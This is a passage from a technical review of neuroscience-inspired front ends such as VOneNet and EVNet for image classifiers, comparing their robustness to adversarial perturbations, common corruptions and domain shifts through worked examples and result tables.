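For example, suppose the network gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of one half each, and one unit of extra response from a neuron raises the cat score by 0.1 and lowers the dog score by 0.1. The variance of the sensitivities is 0.01. A V1 neuron with an average response has a noise variance of about 5.1 on this scale, so the penalty is ½ × 5.1 × 0.01, or about 0.026. Halving the neuron's influence cuts the penalty to a quarter. An attack changes the pixels, which changes $h$, and the same sensitivities determine how much the scores change as a result. If the sensitivities are smaller, the attacker needs a larger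 change.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived this kind of result for noise on a network's input. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended it to noise on hidden layers. In their experiments, networks trained with the penalty instead of the noise followed a very similar course through training.

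The derivation explains what noise can do, but it does not establish that this effect caused the VOneNet's robustness. It assumes small noise, but V1 noise is more than twice as large as the average response, so the neglected terms may matter. A network can also reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, because the variance vanishes when one category has all the probability. Dapello and colleagues did not measure whether the sensitivities in VOneResNet50 were smaller.

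The same reasoning suggests why noise might help an ordinary ResNet50 less, since its first block is trainable. Suppose training makes the first block's responses ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller. A change to the pixels then affects the scores as before, but the variance of V1 noise grows only in proportion to the response, so the penalty drops to about a tenth. Training could therefore reduce the penalty without making the network more robust, unless the rescaling to V1 activity cancels the growth in responses. The VOneBlock's fixed filters prevent this. Fixed weights can't be the whole explanation, though, because Su and Kempe found that noise on fixed random filters gave almost no protection from PGD at the much larger budget of 8/255.

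### The geometry of noisy responses

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) investigated whether VOneNets become robust in the same way as adversarially trained networks. They made 50 slightly perturbed versions of each of 100 photographs and recorded each layer's responses. If every unit in a layer is one dimension of a space, each response is a point, and the responses to the 50 versions of a photograph form a cloud. They measured the clouds' width and the layer's capacity, which is the number of clouds a flat boundary could separate per dimension of the space.

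In the adversarially trained ResNet50, the clouds stayed about equally wide from layer to layer, so small changes to the image caused only small changes inside the network. In VOneResNet50, the clouds widened as they do in an ordinary ResNet50, and they were heavily entangled at the output of the VOneBlock.

VOneResNet50 seems to tolerate small attacks because its responses to an unaltered photograph already vary so much. For small attack budgets, clouds of responses to attacked images had about the same capacity as clouds from noise alone. The 2021 study also tested whether the responses overlap by training a linear classifier to distinguish the block's noisy responses to a photograph from its responses to attacked versions of it. The weaker the attack, the closer the classifier came to guessing. The later layers were trained on the whole range of noisy responses, so they should also classify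 an attacked image correctly if its responses fall within that range.

The overlap test has two weaknesses. Dapello and colleagues reduced the block's 1.6 million responses to 5,000 random combinations before classifying them. An attack changes the responses in the directions that most affect the scores, and random combinations could largely miss this change. The attack in this test also took only one step. The result shows that small attacks are hard to detect in the block's output, but not that they cannot mislead the later layers.

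More noise masks larger attacks, but it also makes categories harder to tell apart. Dapello and colleagues tested a smaller VOneNet on CIFAR-10 and found that increasing Gaussian noise steadily lowered accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. When the noise variance was proportional to each neuron's response, as in V1, accuracy under attack levelled off instead of falling.

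The exact form of the noise mattered little on ImageNet. A VOneResNet50 with the same amount of Gaussian noise on every neuron was only marginally less robust than the original. Robustness evidently depends on noise, but at these small perturbation budgets the noise variance does not have to scale with a neuron's activity as it does in V1.

The same study repeated the noise experiments with speech. The networks had to recognise which of 793 words occurred in a two-second clip. Their first stage was a fixed model of the inner ear, with Gaussian noise added to its output. Using noise only during training made the network more robust, and leaving it on during the test brought the network's robustness close to that of an adversarially trained network. The clouds resembled those of the adversarially trained network when the noise was off and those of VOneResNet50 when it was on. This supports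 the idea that noise acts in two ways and shows that the benefit doesn't require V1 filters or even images.

The geometric analysis does not explain why noise works better with V1 filters. On the capacity measure, the ordinary ResNet50 with added noise resembled the VOneNets, and the VOneResNet50 without noise resembled the ordinary networks. But the noisy ResNet50 is much less robust than VOneResNet50. Dapello and colleagues left the role of the filters an open question.

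The VOneBlock's noise also lacks the correlations found in the real V1, where nearby neurons tend to vary together. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, compared independent and correlated noise in a small network that classified greyscale pictures of clothing. As in a VOneNet, they froze the layers before the noise and trained the layers after it. They made the correlated noise vary most in the directions in which attacks or corruptions moved the network's responses.

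Under a strong attack, with an L∞ budget of 0.1 (about 25 grey levels), the network scored 54% with correlated noise and 26% with independent noise that had the same average variance and was equally strong on every unit. Against motion blur, independent noise was no better than none, while correlated noise roughly doubled the accuracy. The images were much easier than ImageNet's, and the correlations came from the perturbations, not from V1 recordings. Still, the VOneBlock with noise may perform poorly on corrupted images partly because its noise is independent.

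### Matching V1's distribution of filters

In the 2020 ablation, drawing the filter parameters uniformly lowered the average of clean, attacked and corrupted accuracy by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the parameters hardly matter. But in 2023, Barbulescu and colleagues found that uniform sampling made their VOneNet 8.7% less accurate on corrupted images, and they concluded that matching V1's neuronal representations is necessary for robustness.

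Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure. The 0.4 points are an average that includes attacks, on which uniform sampling made no clear difference. The 8.7% is a relative change on corrupted images only, and amounts to about 2 percentage points. A comparison of accuracy on corrupted images in both studies gives a more consistent picture:

| | Dapello and colleagues, 2020 | Barbulescu and colleagues, 2023 |
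|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 224 pixels wide | Tiny ImageNet, 64 pixels wide |
| Categories | 1,000 | 200 |
| Trained layers | ResNet50 | ResNet18 |
| V1 noise | on | removed |
| Highest filter frequency (cycles per degree) | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| Training runs per version | 3 | 4 |
| Corruptions, ordinary network (%) | 38.8 | 22.1 |
| Corruptions, V1 sampling (%) | 40.0 | 23.9 |
| Corruptions, uniform sampling (%) | 38.9 | 21.8 |

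In both studies, a VOneNet with V1's distributions does slightly better than an ordinary network on corrupted images, and uniform sampling removes essentially all of that advantage. The drop is 2.1 points in the 2023 study and 1.1 in the other, and the gap is wider in relative terms because the 2023 baseline is lower.

The loss may be larger in 2023 partly because uniform sampling took the filters further from V1 than it did in 2020. The 2023 bank reproduced V1's correlation between a filter's frequency and the number of cycles in its window, and uniform sampling removed it. The description of the 2020 bank mentions no such correlation, so uniform sampling would have changed less. The wider frequency range in 2023 also allowed a larger difference between the V1 and uniform banks. Removing the noise might matter too, but no experiment has varied the noise and the sampling together.

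Barbulescu and colleagues looked for the cause by grouping the filters by frequency and window size. Later layers gave similar weights to the same groups in both networks (r = 0.75). They then estimated each group's total influence by multiplying its weight, its average response and its number of filters. This influence was almost unrelated across the two networks (r = 0.18). In the uniform network, much of it came from filters that combine a high frequency with a very small window, a combination V1 lacks.

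These filters could plausibly cause the loss, but the analysis doesn't prove that they do. The estimate of influence includes the number of filters in each group, which differed between the networks by design, so some of the mismatch was inevitable. A better test would remove only these filters from the uniform bank and train the network again. Barbulescu and colleagues do rule out the simpler explanation that the V1 version was more robust merely because it blurred the image, since both banks had similar numbers of high-frequency filters.

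The 2023 results do not establish that V1's distributions are necessary, because the study compared them with only one alternative and tested no attacks. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), which adds a model of the retina and LGN, also used VOneNets on Tiny ImageNet without their noise component, which provides most of the protection against attacks.

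In the 2020 ablations, removing all the high-frequency filters raised accuracy on corrupted images from 40.0% to 41.9%, even though it took the filter bank well away from V1's distribution. V1's mixture of filters is therefore not the best one for corrupted images, although it is better than a uniform mixture. For attacks, there was no measurable difference between V1's mixture and the uniform one.

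## Other V1 properties tested on corrupted images

The VOneBlock leaves out many known properties of V1, including how its neurons inhibit one another. Several groups have added such properties to a network, or recombined those already in the block, and measured accuracy under common corruptions. Most used small images, and the gains range from half a percentage point to about eight points.

### An ensemble of V1 variants

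In the 2020 ablations, different versions of the VOneBlock did well on different corruptions. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, tried to combine these advantages. They trained VOneResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet with eight versions of the block. Three versions each had filters from only one band of spatial frequencies: below 2 cycles per degree, from 2 to 5.6, or from 5.6 to 11.2. They then formed an ensemble by averaging the eight networks' scores for each category.

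The table averages their accuracy figures (in per cent) over the corruptions in each group.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 58.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 23.2 |
| Standard VOneResNet18 | 52.3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| Weaker V1 noise | 54.4 | 28.1 | 19.6 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 25.1 |
| No V1 noise | 56.0 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
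| Low frequencies only | 39.0 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 26.6 | 27.3 |
| Middle frequencies only | 49.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| High frequencies only | 54.6 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| Simple cells only | 52.8 | 32.0 | 21.6 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 26.4 |
| Complex cells only | 47.9 | 24.3 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 19.2 |
| Ensemble of the eight variants | 59.3 | 34.6 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 31.0 |
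| Ensemble of eight standard VOneResNet18s | 56.8 | 33.5 | 22.2 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Ensemble of eight ResNet18s | 62.9 | 23.9 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 25.3 |

The ensemble of variants was as accurate as a single ResNet18 on clean pictures and 7.8 points more accurate on corrupted ones, which Baidya and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 38%. It did clearly worse only on the contrast corruption. An ensemble of eight ResNet18s is a fairer baseline, because the variant ensemble also uses eight networks and averaging several networks usually helps whatever they contain. The variant ensemble beat this baseline by 5.6 points on corrupted pictures and trailed it by 3.6 on clean ones. Just under half of the 5.6 points comes from having a V1 front end, and the rest from the variety among the front ends.

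The network with only middle frequencies scored 30.0% on corrupted images, one point less than the ensemble of all eight networks, with about an eighth of the computation. However, it lost ten points of accuracy on clean images. Baidya and colleagues did not combine eight networks of this kind, so combining different variants may not be the best way to improve robustness, even within their own set.

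How much clean accuracy the V1 front end appears to lose also depends on the baseline. The usual ResNet18 shrinks the picture fourfold in its first stage, which is a lot for a picture 64 pixels wide, and it scored 50.5% on clean pictures. Baidya and colleagues halved the shrinkage to match their VOneNet, and ResNet18 rose to 58.9%. The V1 front end would have seemed to improve clean accuracy if they had compared it with the usual version.

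They also tried to squeeze the ensemble into a single network by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher assigns to all the categories. If $f_c$ is a network's score for category $c$, the probabilities are

$$p_c=\frac{e^{f_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{f_k/T}}$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. Suppose that the teacher gives "cat" a score of 10 and "fox" a score of 5. At a temperature of 1, the cat gets 99.3% of the probability and the student learns little more than the label. At 5, the value used here, the cat gets 73% and the fox 27%, so the student also learns that the picture looks somewhat like a fox.

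Distillation worked for only one of the three students. A VOneResNet18 without noise improved from 24.1% to 26.3% on corrupted images and from 56.0% to 57.8% on clean ones. An ordinary ResNet18 gained nothing, and the standard VOneResNet18 gained 0.4 points on corrupted images. The V1 filters evidently helped distillation, and the V1 noise hindered it. Even the successful student kept well under half of the ensemble's advantage over a single ResNet18.

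### Divisive normalisation

Nobody supposes that the brain averages the outputs of eight separate visual systems. Baidya and colleagues suggested divisive normalisation as a more plausible way to combine groups of V1 neurons. It is a standard model in neuroscience, in which each neuron's response is divided by the activity of a pool of other neurons. In a simple form,

$$y_i=\frac{x_i}{\sigma+\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j}$$

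Here $x_i$ is the response of neuron $i$ before normalisation, $w_{ij}$ sets how strongly neuron $j$ suppresses it, and $\sigma$ is a constant that keeps the denominator above zero. Take one neuron that prefers vertical edges and one that prefers horizontal edges, with $\sigma=1$ and all weights equal to 0.5:

| Picture | Vertical, before | Horizontal, before | Vertical, after | Horizontal, after |
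|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | 10 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Same edge at a quarter of the contrast | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Vertical and horizontal edges together | 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the contrast drops to a quarter, the vertical neuron keeps 70% of its response instead of 25%. The third row shows a second effect, which physiologists call cross-orientation suppression. A horizontal edge weakens the vertical neuron's response even though the vertical pattern is unchanged.

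The first effect looks like a remedy for fog and low contrast, where the VOneNet does worst, but its value would depend on whether normalisation comes before or after the V1 noise. A faint edge that is normalised first enters the noisy stage with most of its strength, whereas normalising afterwards divides signal and noise alike and so cannot restore the signal-to-noise ratio.

Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues (2022) added a normalisation layer to the V1 stage of a VOneNet in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*. The network learns this layer's pools, which cover both neighbouring positions and other channels. The new network kept 99% of the standard network's clean accuracy, and its accuracy on corrupted images was 18% higher in relative terms. For a standard network that scores 23%, as ResNet18 does on corrupted Tiny ImageNet, that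 would be a gain of about 4 points.

The 18% comes from a comparison with a network that has no V1 front end, so it includes whatever the V1 filters contribute by themselves. In the noise-free VOneNet of Barbulescu and colleagues, the filters and cell types alone gave a relative gain of about 8%. Normalisation probably adds something beyond this, but the two figures come from different experiments, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much. Cirincione and colleagues also found that normalisation brought the network closer to V1 in its responses to contrast and to the surroundings of a stimulus, but not in every property they compared.

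Normalisation has also been tested in networks without a V1 front end. *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet* (2022) arranges the learned features along a line and lets nearby features suppress each other most, which raised accuracy on clean images by one or two percentage points. In *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation*, Hernández-Cámara, Laparra and Malo (2022) found that normalisation made a street-scene segmentation network less sensitive to uninformative changes in the image.

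### Push-pull inhibition

Some simple cells receive inhibition from cells that prefer the same pattern with light and dark reversed. Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, built this into the first layer of a ResNet. Each learned filter $w$, the push kernel, gets a partner called the pull kernel:

$$w_{\text{pull}}=-w+w_{\max}+w_{\min}$$

where $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest weights in $w$. The output is the rectified push response minus a share $\alpha$ of the rectified pull response:

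$$y=\max(0,\;x*w)-\alpha\,\max(0,\;x*w_{\text{pull}}*A)+b$$

The asterisk stands for convolution, $b$ is a constant, and $A$ averages the pull response over a neighbourhood 3 or 5 positions wide. Unlike the VOneBlock, this layer learns its filters from the training images and has no complex cells or noise.

The filter in the earlier example has weights of +1 in its left half and −1 in its right half, so its pull kernel has −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Where a bright wall on the left meets a dark door on the right, the push kernel responds strongly and the pull kernel hardly at all, so the combined response to the edge stays strong. Bennabhaktula and colleagues expect the two responses to a grainy patch without a clear edge to be similar in size and largely cancel.

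This explanation seems incomplete, judging by their own results. With the example filter, push and pull can never both be positive at the same position, so any cancellation has to come from averaging over neighbours. But in networks trained on 100 ImageNet categories, the reduction in errors on corrupted images was almost the same without averaging (6.8%) as with it (7.1% and 7.2%).

They report the errors on each corruption as a fraction of the ordinary network's, so 1.00 means no change and lower is better. These are some of the results with a neighbourhood of 3 and a learned $\alpha$:

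| Corruption | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, ImageNet | ResNet50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Glass blur | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Fog | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Pixelation | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Mean of all fifteen | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.949 | 0.967 |

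On ImageNet, push-pull inhibition raised ResNet50's accuracy on corrupted images from 33.3% to 35.5%. More than half of the average reduction in errors came from pixelation and elastic transformation. The results for noise differed most between the datasets. Push-pull inhibition removed about an eighth of ResNet50's errors under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 but almost none on ImageNet. The layer's filters were 3 pixels wide for CIFAR-10 and 7 for ImageNet, which may partly explain the difference.

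The loss of accuracy on clean images depends on $\alpha$. In the networks trained on 100 categories, fixed values between 0.5 and 6 raised the error on clean images from 20.7% to about 25% and reduced errors on corrupted ones by roughly 7%. Bennabhaktula and colleagues got the best trade-off by letting the network learn $\alpha$. Most of the learned values were close to zero, which means the network used little inhibition.

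An anti-aliasing method that blurs responses inside the network reached 37.4% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, better than push-pull inhibition, although it changes many layers and push-pull inhibition changes only one. Using both gave 37.9%. The push-pull layer also added to the gains from several kinds of data augmentation.

### Gabor filters and closer matches to V1

A much simpler change is to give the first layer biologically shaped filters and leave out the rest of the V1 model. Benjamin Evans, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers did this in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation* (2022). They had already replaced a network's first layer with Gabor filters in 2020 to make it more robust to noise.

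The Gabor shape alone does not seem to be enough for robustness to a wider range of corruptions, since the uniformly sampled filter bank of Barbulescu and colleagues had no advantage over an ordinary ResNet18. They point out that several other biologically inspired networks also sample their Gabor parameters uniformly.

If resemblance to V1 were what mattered, a network that matches V1 more closely should do better. Galen Pogoncheff, Jacob Granley and Michael Beyeler provide a test of this in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023). They added four mechanisms to the early layers of a ResNet50:

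- Centre-surround filters subtract a wide blur from a narrow one, so they respond to a spot that differs from its surroundings.
- Local receptive fields give every position its own filter, unlike an ordinary convolution.
- Tuned normalisation divides each channel's response mainly by the responses of channels far from it in the network's ordering.
- Cortical magnification samples the middle of the picture finely and the edges coarsely, because V1 devotes more neurons to the centre of gaze.

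The networks were trained on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 pixels, then only the last layer was retrained for Tiny ImageNet. The V1 score in the table is the average of how well the network predicts recorded responses and how closely its units' tuning matches that of V1 neurons.

| Mechanism added | V1 score | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 74.2 | 27.8 | 46.3 |
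| Centre-surround filters | 0.545 | 73.9 | 27.7 | 46.3 |
| Local receptive fields | 0.550 | 74.1 | 27.5 | 46.7 |
| Tuned normalisation | 0.547 | 74.0 | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Cortical magnification | 0.587 | 68.3 | 22.2 | 46.1 |
| All four | 0.605 | 69.4 | 23.1 | 46.3 |

The network with all four mechanisms had a better V1 score than any earlier model on the public Brain-Score ranking, but its accuracy on corrupted images was nearly 5 points lower than the plain ResNet50's because it was already less accurate on clean images. Corruption lowered every network's accuracy by about 46 points, so the closer match to V1 did not make recognition more or less stable.

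Tuned normalisation produced the only gain, half a point, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. It helped most on pixelation (1.3 points) and barely helped on fog or contrast. This is surprising because normalisation should compensate for faint edges. It could happen if the responses were much smaller than the constant in the formula's denominator, since the division would then hardly change them.

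This result does not refute the 18% that Cirincione and colleagues reported. Pogoncheff and colleagues also built that group's version of normalisation, but they compared it only with V1 recordings and did not test it on corrupted images. Their networks also used learned filters instead of a fixed Gabor bank, and the layers after the V1 stage could not adapt to Tiny ImageNet. But the experiment counts against the general idea that a higher V1 score makes a network more robust to corruptions, and it agrees with what Dapello and colleagues told their referee in 2020.

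### A spiking model of V1

The most detailed V1 model in this group, described in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* (Chen, Scherr and Maass, 2022), simulates a patch of mouse V1 and is not a front end. Its 51,978 neurons communicate in spikes and are arranged in layers and wired according to anatomical data. The model learned five tasks at once, including recognizing handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

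The model recognised 92.1% of clean digits, fewer than the convolutional networks Chen and colleagues compared it with. When they added random noise to the pixels, the convolutional networks failed at much lower noise levels than the V1 model. Neither had trained on noisy digits. Removing the layered wiring or the variety of neuron types made the V1 model less robust. Chen and colleagues suspect that much of its robustness comes from each neuron having a mean of 278 inputs, which lets it average over many pixels.

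Digits are an easy case for averaging because they are thick strokes on an empty background. A network can blur away the noise and lose almost nothing it needs, whereas the same blurring would remove the fur and whiskers from a photograph of a cat. The experiment helps show which parts of the wiring matter, but it covers only one corruption and provides little evidence about fog, compression or ImageNet's thousand categories.

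### From small pictures to ImageNet

Four of the variants that Baidya and colleagues tested have counterparts in the 2020 ablations on ImageNet. For each, the table gives the change in accuracy from the standard VOneNet in both studies, in percentage points.

| Change to the block | Corrupted, ImageNet | Corrupted, Tiny ImageNet | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | +1.5 | −0.4 | +2.6 | +3.7 |
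| No complex cells | +0.6 | +1.8 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| No simple cells | −4.8 | −5.4 | −2.1 | −4.4 |
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | +1.9 | +2.8 | −4.7 | −13.3 |

Seven of the eight pairs agree in direction. The results for cell types carry over particularly well. In both studies, a block without simple cells did worse on all fifteen corruptions. V1 noise hurt performance on images with fog and contrast corruptions in both studies. With Tiny ImageNet, removing the noise gained 4.7 points on fog and 3.0 on contrast, less than half as much as with ImageNet.

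The results in the last row are less comparable than they seem, because a Tiny ImageNet picture covers 2 degrees of the visual field and an ImageNet picture covers 8. The stripes of a filter at 2 cycles per degree would repeat 4 times across the smaller picture and 16 times across the larger one. Without finer filters, the Tiny ImageNet network detects little more than blobs, which explains its 13-point loss on clean pictures. Its middle-frequency variant, with 4 to 11 cycles per picture, is closer to the ImageNet network without high frequencies, which has 4 to 16.

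Both of these networks did better than the standard VOneNet on all the noise and blur corruptions, so that benefit of coarse filters seems to hold for both large and small pictures. Results on other corruptions do not carry over from one size to the other. Restricting the filters in this way raised accuracy on JPEG compression by 10 points on Tiny ImageNet but lowered it by about 5 on ImageNet. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which span an eighth of the width of a Tiny ImageNet picture but only a twenty-eighth of an ImageNet one, so it damages different parts of an object at the two sizes. The effect on pixelation also depends on size. The V1 front end improved accuracy by 3.5 points on Tiny ImageNet and 16.3 on ImageNet, and push-pull inhibition likewise helped far more on the larger pictures.

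## Adding the retina and the LGN: the EVNet experiments of 2024 and 2025

The VOneBlock applies its Gabor filters directly to an image's pixels. In the brain, the retina and the LGN adjust the signal for brightness and contrast and compare its colours before it reaches V1. Piper and colleagues put a fixed model of these earlier stages, the SubcorticalBlock, in front of the VOneBlock and called the resulting network an EVNet (Early Vision Network). On ImageNet, it was somewhat more robust than a VOneNet. But the network was almost as robust without the V1 model, so it is hard to credit V1 with the gains.

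### From pixels to LGN responses

The SubcorticalBlock begins with light adaptation, which removes the overall brightness of the picture. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the colour values in the picture, each value $x$ becomes

$$x_{\text{LA}}=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\bar{x}}$$

Suppose the average is 0.4 and one pixel has the value 0.6. The adapted value is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.4 = 0.5. If the light dims by half, the pixel falls to 0.3 and the average to 0.2, so the adapted value is still 0.5. Fog adds light as well as reducing contrast. If it halves every value and then adds 0.4, the pixel becomes 0.7 and the average 0.6, so the adapted value drops to 0.17. Light adaptation therefore compensates for dimming but not for fog.

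The next step models the receptive fields of retinal and LGN cells with centre-surround filters. The standard formula for these is a difference of Gaussians:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\right)-\frac{k_s}{k_c}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\right)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and the surround, and $k_s/k_c$ is the strength of the surround relative to the centre. These filters have no preferred orientation, unlike Gabor filters.

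The block has separate pathways for two kinds of LGN cell. Parvocellular (P) cells have small receptive fields and respond to colour differences, while magnocellular (M) cells have larger receptive fields and do not. The P pathway provides three channels (red-green, green-red and blue-yellow) and the M pathway provides one. Each Gabor filter in the VOneBlock takes one of these four channels as input, instead of a red, green or blue channel. This lets the V1 stage use colour contrasts, such as a red ball against green grass, which no filter in the original VOneNet could detect.

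Contrast normalisation comes third. It is a form of divisive normalisation in which the divisor depends on the contrast nearby:

$$x_{\text{CN}}=\frac{x_{\text{DoG}}}{\Big(c_{50}+\sqrt{x_{\text{DoG}}^2*w_{\text{CN}}}\Big)^{n}}$$

where $x_{\text{DoG}}$ is the filter's response, $w_{\text{CN}}$ is a Gaussian window that averages over the neighbourhood, and the constants $c_{50}$ and $n$ control how strong the effect is. Piper and colleagues arrived at $c_{50}=1.0$ and $n=1.0$ for P cells, and 0.19 and 0.81 for M cells. The table shows what these values do to a strong and a weak response, if the surroundings have the same contrast as the cell's own patch.

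| | Without normalisation | P cells | M cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a strong pattern | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Response at a quarter of the contrast | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Share of the response that remains | 25% | 38% | 53% |

M cells compensate for faint patterns fairly well, but P cells, which supply three of the four channels, do so only weakly.

The LGN has ON cells, which respond to light spots, and OFF cells, which respond to dark spots. Piper and colleagues didn't model the two types separately, because subtracting the rectified OFF response from the rectified ON response gives back the original signed number.

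When the same stimulus is shown repeatedly, the spike counts of LGN cells have a variance below their mean and vary less than those of V1 cells. An EVNet therefore adds a modest amount of noise after the LGN stage and more after the V1 stage, as the block's last step. Piper and colleagues set the two amounts so that the total variance at the output of the V1 stage still equals the mean response, as in a VOneNet.

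### Tuning the block to six LGN properties

Physiologists have fitted many different models to LGN cells, so Piper and colleagues couldn't simply copy the parameters from the literature. Instead, they treated each model cell as an experimental subject. They showed it drifting gratings, varied the width, stripe frequency and contrast of the gratings, and computed six properties from its responses. An automatic search (Bayesian optimisation, with 640 trials for each cell type) then looked for parameters that minimised

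$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left[\log_2\!\left(\frac{R_i}{\bar r_i}\right)\right]^2$$

where $R_i$ is the model's value for property $i$ and $\bar r_i$ is the average that physiologists measured. Because of the logarithm, a value twice too large costs as much as one twice too small.

| Property | P cells, measured | P cells, model | M cells, measured | M cells, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre radius (degrees) | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
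| Surround radius (degrees) | 0.279 | 0.289 | 0.602 | 0.620 |
| Excitation radius (degrees) | 0.236 | 0.094 | 0.289 | 0.125 |
| Inhibition radius (degrees) | 0.564 | 0.226 | 0.869 | 0.609 |
| Suppression index | 0.808 | 0.710 | 0.719 | 0.610 |
| Saturation index | 0.095 | 0.200 | 0.365 | 0.410 |

The excitation and inhibition radii describe how the response first grows and then shrinks as a patch of grating gets wider. The suppression index measures how much the response shrinks, and the saturation index measures how much it levels off at high contrast.

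The model matches the centre and surround almost exactly, but its excitation radii are less than half the measured ones. It also has only one average cell per channel, whereas real LGN cells vary widely. Piper and colleagues list this limitation in their conference slides. An EVNet assumes that the picture spans 7 degrees at 32 pixels per degree, so the centre of a P cell has a radius of only 1.3 pixels.

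### The 2024 version on small pictures

An earlier form of the block had no noise and took its parameters directly from published measurements. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* reports tests of it on Tiny ImageNet with two back-ends. RetinaNets are the networks with only the retina and LGN stage. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the right-hand columns show averages over the fifteen corruptions.

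| Front end | ResNet18, clean | VGG16, clean | ResNet18, corrupted | VGG16, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 45.1 | 22.0 | 16.8 |
| V1 only (VOneNet) | 57.4 | 43.1 | 24.3 | 17.3 |
| Retina and LGN only (RetinaNet) | 57.6 | 43.7 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Retina, LGN and V1 (EVNet) | 55.7 | 43.6 | 26.0 | 20.4 |

The abstract reports relative gains with ResNet18 of 12.3% for the RetinaNet and 18.5% for the EVNet, which are 2.7 and 3.9 percentage points in absolute terms. The retina and LGN helped at least as much as V1, and with VGG16 the V1 model alone hardly helped. Adding V1 to the retina and LGN still gained another 1.3 points with either back-end, so the two stages seemed to contribute something different in these noise-free networks. The experiments on these networks did not include adversarial attacks.

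### Results on ImageNet

In the 2025 experiments, Piper and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet50, a VOneResNet50 and an EVResNet50 with the same procedure. They tested the models on attacks, corruptions and domain shifts (pictures of the ImageNet categories in another style). The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Test | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.4 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
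| Twelve attacks | 8.3 | 26.1 | 28.3 |
| All corruptions | 38.8 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
| Noise | 29.2 | 35.9 | 39.6 |
| Blur | 34.6 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| Weather | 36.1 | 32.6 | 30.6 |
| Digital | 49.5 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| All domain shifts | 33.4 | 37.1 | 38.1 |
| Cartoon | 51.2 | 55.5 | 57.1 |
| Coloured-pencil drawing | 20.9 | 30.5 | 33.9 |
| Mixed renditions (ImageNet-R) | 35.4 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| Black-and-white sketch | 23.3 | 23.1 | 22.7 |
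| Textures from paintings | 36.3 | 38.8 | 38.6 |

Piper and colleagues' main result is that the EVNet outperforms the ordinary network by 9.3 percentage points (36.1 against 26.8) on a combined score, the mean of the results for attacks, corruptions and domain shifts. Attacks contribute 6.7 of those points, domain shifts 1.6 and corruptions 1.0. The VOneResNet50, which lacks the retina and LGN, scores 34.5, so adding them accounts for only 1.6 points of the improvement. It also lowers the score on clean images by another 2.5 points.

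Compared with the ordinary network, the EVNet gains more than the VOneNet on noise and blur corruptions but loses more on weather corruptions, where it is 5.5 points behind. The weather result is disappointing for a model that adjusts for brightness and contrast.

More than half of the gain on domain shifts comes from the coloured-pencil drawings, and another quarter from the cartoons. Computer programs made both sets by altering ImageNet photographs, so the objects keep their original outlines and positions. Neither front end helped on the sketches, which people drew independently. The EVNet seems to tolerate changes in a photograph's surface appearance better than changes in how someone depicts the object.

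### Accuracy by attack budget

The twelve attacks used PGD, with four budgets for each norm. The L∞ budgets were 1/1020, 1/255, 4/255 and 16/255, and the L1 budgets were 40, 160, 640 and 2,560. For L2, the text of the 2025 work lists budgets of 0.15, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4, but its results table lists 0.15, 0.6, 2.4 and 9.6.

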